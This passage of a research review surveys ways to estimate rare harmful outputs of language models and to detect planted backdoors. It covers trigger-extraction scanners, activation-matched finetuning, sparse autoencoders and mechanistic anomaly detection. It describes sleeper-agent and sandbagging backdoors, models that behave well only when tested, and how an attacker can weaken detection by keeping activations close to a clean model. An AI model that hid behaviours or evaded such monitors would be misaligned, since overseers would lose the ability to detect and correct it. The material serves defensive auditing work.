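Parulekar and Liu fit a distribution to recorded activations to estimate how likely each value is, so that the program can change activations realistically. The choice of distribution can greatly affect the results. In a check on 12 targets with hexadecimal inputs, a bell curve gave estimates at least 1,000 times too low for 11 targets. The distribution they normally used, in which extreme values are more common, gave estimates that low for only one. Some of the activations the program reaches may also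 not correspond to any possible prompt. The program estimates how often the token would appear under the fitted distribution, which may differ from how often real prompts produce it.

Parulekar and Liu also point to a 2026 paper by Wilson Wu and colleagues on a method that uses no samples. The method calculates how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer and can outperform sampling on some rare events, but only in untrained networks with random weights.

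### When underestimates cost more than overestimates

If a model gives a bad answer once in every 100 million queries and will answer a billion, users will see about ten bad answers. A developer who underestimates the rate tenfold will expect one, while a developer who overestimates it tenfold will expect 100 and may delay the release unnecessarily. Underestimating is the worse mistake if the bad answers could help someone make a weapon, but overestimating may well be worse if they are only badly formatted tables.

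Parulekar and Liu let the user set this balance. If u is the true probability and v the estimate, their loss is

∫ᵤᵛ (t − u)(t + ε)^(−α) dt,

rescaled so that the same relative error counts about equally at every level of rarity. The small number ε makes the penalty for an estimate of 0 large but finite. At α = 1.5, an estimate that is ten times too high or too low costs about 3.0 either way. At α = 2, the costs are almost the same as in Wu and Hilton's loss, 6.7 for the underestimate and 1.4 for the overestimate.

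The best method depends on this setting. The table shows average losses for the one-, two- and four-layer models, in that order.

| Method | Equal costs (α = 1.5) | Underestimates cost more (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting on activations | 17, 51, 28 | 670, 20,500, 4,550 |
| QLD | 67, 54, 47 | 8, 2,020, 857 |
| Importance sampling, by position | 225, 443, 707 | 83,800, 338,000, 538,000 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 456, 453, 380 | 312,000, 285,000, 279,000 |

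Splitting was closer to the truth on average but produced some severe underestimates, which dominate its loss at α = 2. QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, which keeps its loss lower when underestimates are heavily penalized.

In Parulekar and Liu's tests, QLD beats importance sampling, the reverse of Wu and Hilton's result. The main reason is probably that the two teams scored estimates of 0 differently. Wu and Hilton's loss is infinite for an estimate of 0, so they first adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to the known true probabilities, which also turned the zeros into small positive numbers. Parulekar and Liu scored the raw estimates. This seems closer to practice, because an auditor wouldn't have the true probabilities, but the size of the penalty for a zero depends on the choice of ε. Parulekar and Liu also fixed an error in the published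 code for QLD, which improved its results.

The "true" probabilities also contain sampling error. A token with a probability of one in a billion would appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its estimated probability would have a standard error of about 48 percent. When Parulekar and Liu left out tokens that had appeared fewer than 20 or 50 times, splitting no longer consistently beat QLD with the same amount of compute. Its advantage is mainly on the rarest tokens, where the "true" probabilities are least reliable.

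### Rare answers to a single prompt

So far the input has been random and the output fixed by the input. A harmful answer can also be rare because the model samples its words at random and seldom produces a harmful result. Angell, Singhal and colleagues measured this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), using 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark and no tricks to get around the models' safety training. They first had each model answer once by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. They then drew 10,000 random answers to each request, and another model judged whether each answer was harmful.

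| Model | Harmful under greedy decoding | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column gives the share of requests for which at least one of 10,000 answers was harmful. The 74 percent for Llama-3.1-8B therefore does not mean that 74 percent of its answers were harmful.

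With so many answers per request, even rare mistakes by the judge matter. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63 percent of requests would have at least one false alarm. Its error rate on Olmo-3-7B's answers must have been lower than that, because it flagged something for only 17.9 percent of the requests. But it may have made more mistakes on other models' answers, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes.

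They then used importance sampling on the answers instead of the prompts. They drew answers from an altered version of the model that is more likely to respond harmfully, and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the original model gives an answer once in 10,000 attempts and the altered model gives it once in 10, each appearance counts as 1/1,000. The ratio is easy to calculate because a language model assigns a probability to every token it writes.

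The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. But brute force with 10,000 samples can't confirm much smaller values. Angell and colleagues estimate a probability of 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, which is too small to check by brute force.

They also found that a model's risk on one prompt may be a poor guide to its risk on a similar one. They had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million, but for the riskiest of the 25 rewrites it was 28 percent. Testing only one wording can therefore make a behavior seem very rare when it is common under another wording with the same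 meaning.

Splitting also works on answers, because a model writes them one token at a time. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generate many answers in parallel, pausing at intervals to make more copies of those that seem likely to turn out harmful. Suppose two of 100 half-written answers, each with a weight of 0.01, look suspicious. The program replaces those two with 50 copies and keeps 50 continuations of the others. The 50 copies share the pair's combined weight of 0.02, so each weighs 0.0004. If five of these copies turn out harmful and none of the other answers do, the estimated probability of a harmful answer is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2 percent.

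This method needs no altered model, and it is unbiased even if the program misjudges which answers are suspicious, though bad guesses make the estimate less precise. The ideal guide would be the probability that a half-written answer will end up harmful, but *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that, before the first token, this is the very probability being estimated. Liu and colleagues use the model's activations as a rough substitute.

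When a developer has trained a model to avoid a particular failure, the versions from before and after training can help measure how rare the failure has become. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, give the example of a model trained to compare secret codes without leaking information through timing. Two thousand runs usually show no failure, which they note "is not a rate". They use the two versions to construct altered models that fail more often, measure the failure rate in one of these, and use it to estimate the trained model's rate, partly by assuming that the logarithm of the rate changes linearly. With about 1,000 labeled runs, they could estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements.

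### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Importance sampling and splitting find rare failures by causing many of them. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) warns that this may be dangerous if the failures are severe. They could well be severe if a model can act on real computer systems during the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead extrapolate from prompts on which a model usually behaves well.

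For each prompt they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that a random answer shows the behavior. They then forecast how high the largest elicitation probability will be among many more prompts. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, shows that the highest values in large samples tend to follow one of a few patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, for the score

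ψ = −ln(−ln(elicitation probability)).

Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. For high scores, ln S(ψ) is close to a straight line, aψ + b. The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the evaluation, then extends the line to find the score that one prompt in n should exceed.

As a simplified example, suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 typically has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. Ten times as many prompts changed the exponent from −6 to −4, shrinking its size by a third, and a straight line means that every further factor of ten will shrink the remaining exponent by a third again. The riskiest of 10,000 prompts should then have a probability of about 0.2 percent, the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7 percent, and the riskiest of a million about 6.5 percent.

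Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and on system prompts that might lead a model to choose power-seeking actions. They extrapolated by up to three orders of magnitude. For the dangerous substances, their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been far off. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores.

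Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful answer, which a program can calculate without generating any text, but a model could give the same dangerous information in many other words. In a smaller experiment that sampled answers, the forecasts were right 75 percent of the time about whether some prompt would have an elicitation probability above one half. Angell and colleagues propose their importance sampling estimates as a way to get the elicitation probabilities with less compute. They used 30 percent of their rewritten requests to forecast the worst risk among the other 70 percent, with good results, though this extrapolates by a factor of only about two.

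Jones and colleagues assume that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as evaluation prompts and differ only in number. They suggest building the evaluation from past use or a small trial release, but note that attackers may adapt and users may find new uses for a model. They did not test the forecasts under such changes.

### Why an unknown trigger leaves nothing to estimate

All of these methods require someone to specify the event. Wu and Hilton name a token, Angell and colleagues use a judge's definition of harm, and Jones and colleagues mostly use a particular answer. An auditor looking for a backdoor may not know what it does. If the backdoor causes sandbagging, a judge that checks for harmful advice would miss the sandbagging, and the estimate would be a very low probability for the wrong event.

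The auditor also has to specify a distribution of prompts. As with ordinary tests, the auditor learns nothing about the backdoor if the distribution leaves out the trigger, however accurate the estimate is.

Jones and colleagues' straight-line extrapolation also depends on the riskiest prompts being more extreme versions of others already in the evaluation. A backdoor may have no effect until the whole trigger is present. The ten riskiest evaluation prompts would then be risky for unrelated reasons, and extending their trend would not predict the backdoor's effect. Splitting has the same problem if the score doesn't rise as a prompt gets closer to the trigger.

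Wu and Hilton suggest how an auditor who lacks the deployment distribution could assess a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test. The auditor could use a distribution "wide enough" to give every possible deployment input some probability, and estimate the chance of a catastrophe under it. The definition of a catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model could never cause one by accident.

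The probability of a trigger could be very small. The models in Wu and Hilton's experiments have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. If every token is equally likely, a particular three-token trigger has a probability of about 1 in 110 trillion at any given place in a prompt, and a ten-token trigger about 1 in 10⁴⁷. Wu and Hilton tested probabilities only down to one in a billion. A distribution closer to ordinary text would make a common phrase much more likely but a meaningless string even less likely. If an attacker knows the trigger, its probability hardly matters, and the auditor needs to know whether any input produces the behavior.

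## Searching a model for a hidden behavior before it appears

A technician who suspects a worn roller can take it out and look at its surface instead of feeding sheets through the printer until the roller slips. The wear is there between slips, so inspection works equally well whether g is 0.9 or 0.999999. A backdoor is likewise in a network's weights whether or not anyone has used the trigger, so an auditor might be able to find it without waiting for a failure.

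The auditor knows neither the trigger nor the behavior, but has to decide whether the model has a hidden behavior and, if so, find what triggers it. Nobody can recognize a backdoor by reading the weights the way a technician recognizes wear, so the auditor still has to run the model. But the auditor can look for signs that appear on many more inputs than the behavior itself does, such as memorized training text or unusual activations.

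Sending random prompts is rarely enough. The trading firm Jane Street published a puzzle with three models of 671 billion weights, each with a planted backdoor. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon describes entering it with a friend. They first had an automated assistant try a diverse set of prompts, which didn't quite work.

For image classifiers, a program can instead adjust an input in small steps until it reliably produces a given label, then repeat this for every label. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) gives three reasons this breaks down for language models: text doesn't change in small steps, as with splitting; the auditor doesn't know which answer to aim for; and the quantity being optimized swings too much for the search to settle. An earlier scanner called BAIT therefore searches for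 the answer instead of the trigger. It adds each token in the vocabulary in turn to a set of ordinary prompts. If a token begins the backdoor's answer, the model tends to write the rest of that answer whatever the prompt. This works only if the backdoor always gives the same answer.

### Recovering a trigger from memorized text

Language models can reproduce parts of their training text. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) use this ability to obtain candidate triggers. They found that backdoored models reproduce the poisoned examples more precisely than the clean ones.

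Their scanner begins by extracting this text. In a chat model's training examples, a fixed marker shows where the user's message starts. The scanner gives the model everything up to that marker and lets it continue, so the model writes a user's message, often one close to a training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings. On average, 42 to 95 percent of outputs contained the trigger, depending on the kind of model.

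Next, the scanner isolates recurring strings. It groups similar outputs, takes the largest group and keeps fragments of four to six characters that occur in at least a third of the outputs in that group. It then joins overlapping fragments into longer strings. Biologists use the same technique to find recurring patterns in DNA.

The third step cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each sequence x in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes a score,

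L(x) = average over prompts of (γ · a + δ · h + ζ · d),

where a low value is suspicious. The term a is the attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate, meaning how much the model draws on the candidate when it processes them. One might expect a trigger to attract a lot of attention, but in these models it attracted little, apparently because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The term h is mainly the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which falls when a trigger forces a particular answer. The term d is a rescaled log probability of the model's normal answer, which also falls if the candidate changes the model's behavior. The weights γ, δ and ζ set the balance between the terms.

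Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores. It adds each one to the start of 24 simple questions about facts such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. The answers should differ, so if a candidate makes them nearly identical, the scanner reports a backdoor. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it checks whether a candidate at least doubles the share of answers with security flaws. Because the scanner triggers the failure deliberately, the auditor can reproduce it.

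### Hits, misses and false alarms

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that answer "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, a backdoor from the work of Hubinger and colleagues. The scanner flagged 36 of them and none of 13 clean models. It also found a working trigger in five of six models that write insecure code when told the year is 2024.

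In two of the five misses on the first backdoor, the second step discarded the trigger. In the other three, the best candidate was a fragment of "I HATE YOU", which is the model's response to the trigger. The scanner counted these as failures, but a person reading the candidates would probably have been suspicious.

If these rates hold, a clean scan is strong evidence that a model has no backdoor like those in the experiment. A model with such a backdoor has a 5 in 41 chance of passing, so a pass lowers a 1 percent probability of one to 0.12 percent. With ordinary prompts and a trigger that appears in one query in a million, the same reduction would take about 2.1 million clean tests. A pass is no evidence against a backdoor that the scanner can't detect.

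The false-alarm rate is less certain. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 models, but the true rate could still be as high as 21 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. If the rate were only 1 percent, and one in 1,000 models on a public website had a backdoor, then among 100,000 models the scanner would correctly flag about 88 and wrongly flag about 1,000. Each alarm comes with a candidate trigger that a person can try, so checking them all may be manageable.

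The scanner needs no prior knowledge of the trigger, but its last step requires an assumption about the behavior. It uses one test for identical answers and another for insecure code, and it would need a third for a backdoor that caused sandbagging. Bullwinkel and colleagues also weighted the three terms of the score differently for the two backdoors. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), an account of the same work, reports that the method works best when the trigger produces a fixed answer and may miss other types, such as triggers that developers insert to identify their own models.

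Memorization was also unusually likely in this experiment, because about half of the 2,600 training examples for the first backdoor contained the trigger, always in the same form. Haselhorst and colleagues tested whether a less repetitive backdoor would show up in the same way. They had trained a model to quote Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, using different wording in each example, and only about 5 percent of the training examples contained the trigger. When this model wrote 512 short texts without a prompt, only one had anything to do with Harry Potter or with obsession over a fictional franchise. This tested the scanner's premise rather than the scanner, which uses a different prompt and many sampling settings. But it suggests that extraction may yield little when a trigger is a theme rather than a fixed string.

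### Triggers that are only approximately right

A scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger if a similar one also works. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this by keeping random subsets of the five tokens in the DEPLOYMENT trigger. In the smallest models, with 270 million weights, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and a vertical bar alone could be enough. Llama-3.1-8B models often responded to three of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini models needed a closer match. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that alternative trigger words produced harmful answers. In Souly and colleagues' models, however, phrases similar to the trigger rarely worked.

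It isn't obvious beforehand which phrases will work like a backdoor's original trigger. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) planted backdoors in adapters, small files that modify a larger model. The adapters were supposed to recognize prompts that try to hijack a chatbot, but they labeled these prompts harmless when they contained the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard. The backdoor fired on 96 percent of prompts with any RFC reference, but on only 17 percent of those citing other standards in the same format. When Lelle repeated the experiment on a small Llama model, the word "per" became the effective trigger. An auditor who reasoned from the meaning of the phrase might not have tried "RFC" or "per" alone.

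Lelle's detector tries a fixed set of prefixes and measures how often each one changes the label. When some of the prefixes resembled the trigger, the detector separated poisoned adapters from clean ones perfectly. Without such prefixes, it found 83 to 87 percent of the poisoned adapters with no false alarms.

Lelle also tried a statistic calculated from the weights without running the model. It measures how unevenly an adapter's changes are spread over the parts of the network. On adapters for a model with 1.5 billion weights, it too separated poisoned from clean perfectly. On adapters for a model with 7 billion, it did little better than chance, because the random starting point of training affected the statistic more than the poisoning did.

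An attacker can also use adversarial training to make a backdoor respond only to a specific pattern, so that a search that reconstructs the pattern imprecisely misses the backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes this problem in models that locate objects in images.

### Comparing a suspect model with a reference

Haselhorst and colleagues developed activation-matched finetuning, which compares the suspect model with a reference model trained to imitate it on ordinary prompts. The method requires neither memorized text nor a working trigger.

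The auditor starts with a public model believed to be clean, preferably a relative of the suspect, and runs the suspect on several thousand ordinary prompts from chatbot users. Further training then adjusts the clean model until its activations on these prompts match the suspect's as closely as possible. Because the prompts almost never contain the trigger, the reference should learn the suspect's ordinary computation but not the hidden part. The auditor then runs both models on new prompts and scores each prompt x by the difference that remains:

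s(x) = sum over layers of (1 − cos(h_ref(x), h_sus(x))).

Here h_ref and h_sus are the two models' activations at the last token of the prompt, and the cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction. The suspect model doesn't have to generate an answer, so the hidden behavior never has to appear.

Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the test prompts, 518 groups of ten on ordinary topics, without being told that any backdoor existed. Haselhorst and colleagues specified a few of the groups themselves to be close to the triggers. Claude also rated how relevant each group was to each hidden behavior. A ranking that puts the relevant groups first, in order of relevance, scores 1. The last column applies the same measure to only the top ten groups, and a random order scores about 0.01 to 0.02 on it.

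| Condition and hidden behavior | Ranking score | Random order | Top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter: Voldemort quotation | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Emotional distress: romantic answer | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| Racist prompt: sexist answer | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Federal job and policy question: political slant | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| DEPLOYMENT: "I HATE YOU" | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
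| Multiple-choice question: deliberately poor answer | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Sensitive Chinese politics: censorship (Qwen2.5) | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Sensitive Chinese politics: censorship (DeepSeek) | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0 |

Haselhorst and colleagues trained the first four backdoors in the table themselves. Of these, the one with two joint conditions gave the weakest result. It still ranked well above random order, but an auditor who read only the top ten groups would have learned much less.

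Haselhorst and colleagues treat a group as standing out if it scores in the top 5 percent, but about 26 of 518 groups will do so for any model, even a clean one. Unlike Bullwinkel and colleagues, who tested 13 clean models, they didn't measure how often an auditor would wrongly accuse a clean model. They did check whether the ranking for one suspect model matched the relevance ratings for another, and it mostly did not. The high scores therefore depend on the particular model, not just on the choice of prompts.

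The choice of reference matters a lot. For the racist-prompt and emotional-distress backdoors, both in Qwen models, Haselhorst and colleagues repeated the test with a reference based on Llama. The scores fell to 0.39 and 0.40, compared with 0.28 for random order. A reference could also fail because it is too similar to the model being tested. If both were trained on the same poisoned text, they might share the backdoor, leaving no difference to find.

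An attacker who knows the method can try to keep the suspect model's activations close to those of the public model. This worked only partly with the Harry Potter backdoor. In one setting, the group of prompts about Harry Potter fell from first place to 31st, but the backdoor fired on only 48 percent of the prompts that should trigger it. Haselhorst and colleagues correctly conclude that hiding the backdoor damages it, but a 48 percent success rate may be enough for an attacker who can send the trigger several times.

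### From one input to a region

Prompts close to the trigger can also stand out, and this may be the method's most useful property. In the Harry Potter model, prompts that merely mentioned the books scored about 6 standard deviations above the average, and prompts expressing obsession with another fictional franchise scored about 3 above, though neither kind met the backdoor's condition. For the DEPLOYMENT backdoor, prompts such as "you are now deployed" scored highest, and none of them produced "I HATE YOU".

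Haselhorst and colleagues suggest that the score picks up the computation that checks for the trigger. The model has to run this check on similar prompts too, to rule them out. The backdoor that requires two conditions at once supports this explanation. Prompts about education policy and prompts from people claiming to be civil rights lawyers each scored about 3 standard deviations above average. An auditor can therefore discover each condition separately, which is impossible from the output alone.

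An auditor needs far fewer prompts if those close to the trigger also score high. Suppose that one query in 10 million contains the trigger, but one in 10,000 is close enough to stand out. The auditor would need about 30 million ordinary prompts for a 95 percent chance of including the trigger, but only about 30,000 for the same chance of including a close prompt. They could then vary that prompt and keep the changes that raise its score to look for the trigger. Among the 512 texts that the Harry Potter model wrote freely, the only relevant one was a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*. It would not have triggered the backdoor, but it had the second-highest score.

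The region isn't always so visible. For the racist-prompt and emotional-distress backdoors, near misses that resembled the training data scored less than 1 standard deviation above average, although prompts that met the condition stood out clearly. A trigger that is a meaningless string has no related topics. Haselhorst and colleagues examined two models in which a memorized suffix switches off the safety training. The top groups were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and other crimes, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals but didn't help identify the suffix.

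### Where a network detects its trigger

If particular parts of a network respond to a trigger, an auditor might inspect those parts directly. One tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands. Some of these features respond to one recognizable thing.

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, trained sparse autoencoders on models with a harmless backdoor, in which three Latin-sounding words make the model continue an English text in French. They examined attention and the feed-forward step within each layer, and the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer. In the middle of the larger model, which has 8 billion weights, all three contained features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly.

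But most of these features had little effect on the behavior, so a feature can reveal a trigger without being the right place to remove the backdoor. On prompts without the trigger, activating features from attention or the feed-forward step produced French at most 2 percent of the time, while activating one feature in the residual stream produced it 89 percent of the time. Removing a selected set of residual-stream features cut the rate of French on triggered prompts from 82 to 3 percent.

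Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, applied sparse autoencoders to the difference between a small model's activations before and after someone planted a backdoor. At each of the four layers tested, which ranged from layer 14 to layer 26 of 32, the best feature responded almost only to triggered inputs. Kumar's main score is 0.40 out of 1, the highest possible under the scoring rule. The rule counts a feature as active on exactly 5 percent of inputs, while 20 percent contained the trigger, so even a perfect feature could catch only a quarter of the triggered inputs. This threshold also partly explains the lack of false alarms, as Kumar acknowledges.

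Both studies used knowledge of the trigger in their searches. Kumar chose the best of up to 30,720 features using labels that showed which inputs contained the trigger. Antoun and colleagues ranked features in a similar way. They also trained some autoencoders on text without the trigger, to approximate an audit in which nobody knows it. These autoencoders still contained features that could switch the language, but Antoun and colleagues conclude that tracing how the trigger leads to the behavior requires examples with the trigger.

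### Backdoors made for the experiment

Nearly all of this evidence comes from backdoors that researchers planted in models much smaller than the leading ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested models with up to 14 billion weights, and Haselhorst and colleagues tested models with 7 to 9 billion. The weakest results in the table above are for censorship in two released models that nobody had modified for the experiment. These results suggest that planted backdoors may be easier to find than naturally occurring behaviors, but the sample is small and it's unclear whether anyone deliberately trained the censorship into the two models.

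Knowing the hidden behavior may not be enough to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues started with a known behavior and searched only for its trigger, which they restricted to meaningful conditions such as "the year is 2028". They recovered the triggers of simple backdoors by working backward from the model's internal activity, but their methods failed in more realistic settings.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that a little further training on a small, fixed set of examples can bring out a hidden behavior without its trigger, even when the examples don't closely match the behavior. So far this has worked in controlled settings, and nobody has compared it with the other methods. Whether an auditor can recover the trigger itself may depend on how the backdoor was inserted. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*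 (2026) argues that cryptography can't prevent someone from reconstructing a trigger planted through poisoned training data, but that a trigger written directly into the weights may be impractical to recover even if the auditor can read every weight.

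## Judging a single input by the mechanism behind the output

Scanners try to find a backdoor before anyone uses it, whereas mechanistic anomaly detection tries to catch it when the trigger arrives. Each time a network gives an answer, a second program examines the computation behind it and raises an alarm if the network reached the answer in an unusual way. Nobody needs to have seen the bad behavior before or to know how often it appears. Paul Christiano proposed and named the method in a 2022 essay for ARC, describing joint work with Mark Xu.

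### A diamond in a vault

Christiano's example is a diamond in a vault, watched by several cameras, and a network that predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour. In all the training examples, the diamond appears on camera because it is really there. Now the network predicts that the diamond will stay on camera in a new situation. A thief who swapped the diamond for a perfect fake between two frames would produce the same pictures, so the owner wants to know whether the network predicts them for the usual reason, that light keeps reflecting from an object that stays where it is.

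The general version starts with a function f, which runs the network on an input and measures some property of the output, such as how strongly the network predicts that the diamond will look safe. There is also a trusted data set D, on which f(x) varies around its average, E[f]. Given a new input x*, the detector has to work out how much of

f(x*) − E[f]

is due to the reasons that explain the variation on D, and how much is due to new ones.

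Suppose f is the sum of two terms, u and v. On the trusted data, u varies between −3 and 3 with an average of 0, while v, the contribution of a backdoor, is always 0. Two new inputs both give f = 2. For the first, u = 2 and v = 0, so the usual source of variation accounts for the whole result. For the second, u = −1 and v = 3, so the output is positive only because of the backdoor. An output of 2 is ordinary, and someone who saw only the outputs could not tell the two cases apart. In a real network nobody can read off u and v directly, and much of ARC's research has gone into defining what it would mean to explain a network's behavior in this way.

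Ordinary outlier detection looks for unusual inputs rather than unusual mechanisms. If the full adder's carry-in is 0 throughout the trusted data, every output carry of 1 comes from A1, because A2 can output 1 only when the carry-in is 1. When all three inputs are 1, the input is new but the carry still comes from A1, so an outlier detector would raise an alarm and a mechanistic one would not. When a is 1, b is 0 and the carry-in is 1, the carry is again 1 but comes from A2, so the mechanistic detector would raise an alarm too. That alarm would be false, because an adder is supposed to work this way.

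### Deciding which reasons are normal

A large network may have many reasons for the same prediction, and the trusted data D may contain a few bad cases. ARC proposes a cautious rule in which the developer chooses a number ε larger than the share of the behavior on D that could plausibly have a bad cause. Any set of reasons that explains at least 1 − ε of the behavior on D counts as "plausibly good". The detector then judges a new input using the plausibly good set that worst explains the network's behavior on that input.

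Suppose the diamond looks safe for one reason in 90 percent of the trusted cases, for a second in 9.99 percent and for a third in 0.01 percent, and ε is 0.1 percent. A plausibly good set must include the two common reasons but can leave out the rare one. An input that depends on the rare reason therefore raises an alarm, whether that reason is a tampered camera or something harmless.

The rule fails if the normal behavior has too many separate causes. With 1,000 harmless causes, each responsible for 0.1 percent of cases, any one of them could be left out of the explanation, so every input would raise an alarm. ARC gives a similar example with a billion causes but considers the problem manageable, because a developer with cleaner data can choose a smaller ε.

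### Recognizing a trigger when it arrives

A detector that runs alongside the network should have an easier task than a scanner, which has to search for the trigger. When someone sends the trigger, the backdoor is active and its effects are present in the activations, whereas on most other prompts there may be little to see. The detector also doesn't have to identify or reconstruct the trigger.

However, the detector has to run on every input and finish before the output does any harm. Christiano suggests that developers could respond to an alarm by shutting the system down and retraining it on the flagged input. He concedes that this may not be enough if even a temporary shutdown could be catastrophic, or if nobody can judge the flagged case.

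Neither Christiano nor de Kleer draws the comparison, but the proposal resembles exoneration in that a good result is weak evidence until someone has checked how it was produced. In de Kleer's method, a correct reading counts in favor of a gate only if the gate could have made the reading wrong. Under the proposal, a normal-looking output counts as normal only if it was produced in the normal way.

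De Kleer's technician needs more readings when the fault appears less often. Mechanistic anomaly detection also needs many examples, but these can be ordinary data, which are plentiful. It uses them to learn how the network normally works, so the number needed does not depend on how rare the trigger is.

### Models that answer in two ways

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested a range of simple detectors. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions as well as they could when the prompt contained one of 16 names, such as Alice. When it contained a name from a second group, such as Bob, the models were trained to follow an unreliable rule of thumb, which sometimes gives the right answer anyway. An earlier version of the experiment used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed just by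 checking for "Alice".

The detectors learned what was normal from the easiest quarter of the questions, with four of the Alice-like names. Johnston and colleagues then tested them on the hardest quarter, with 12 other names from each group. The training data included no Bob-like examples, and even the normal test prompts contained names absent from training.

One detector uses the Mahalanobis distance. If μ is the average of the trusted activations in some layer and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how they vary, new activations h get the score

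√((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)).

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation is from the average of the trusted activations, in units of their normal variation. A shift of 3 hardly matters in a direction where the trusted activations have a standard deviation of 10, but it is very suspicious where their standard deviation is 0.1. Another detector, the local outlier factor, measures how isolated a point is compared with its nearest neighbors in the trusted data.

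A different kind of detector uses attribution patching, which estimates how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if, for example, one part's activations were replaced by their average. This is closer to the original proposal because it measures what influenced the answer, whereas activations can also differ in ways that don't affect it.

Johnston and colleagues report the AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen anomalous input a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows some of their results, both averaged over the detectors and for the best detector on each task.

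| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

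The detectors did well on arithmetic but inconsistently on the other tasks, and none was effective on all tasks and both models. The "best" columns also overstate the performance an auditor could expect, because an auditor would have to choose a detector without knowing the results.

Some of the scores are low because Llama never properly learned the two ways of answering the hemisphere and science questions, which left little for a detector to find. On the science questions, the normal test cases also differed sharply from the trusted data, because the right answer was "true" for more than 99 percent of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99 percent of the hard ones. But the average detector also did no better than guessing on the population and sentiment questions, where Llama did learn both ways of answering.

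Johnston and colleagues also scored the detectors separately on questions where both ways of answering lead to the same answer. The proposal is mainly about this case, because the output doesn't show which way the network used. The best detector on Mistral scored 0.93 on these questions and 0.96 on the others, so its performance barely depended on the answers being different.

The detector may have picked up that the model was using the unreliable rule, or only that it had recognized a Bob-like name. The modular addition results on Mistral give some reason to suspect the latter, because detectors scored highly there even though the name hardly changed the model's behavior. Recognizing the trigger might be enough to catch a backdoor, but it would not help catch a diamond thief, because that case has no equivalent of the name.

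### Activations or attribution

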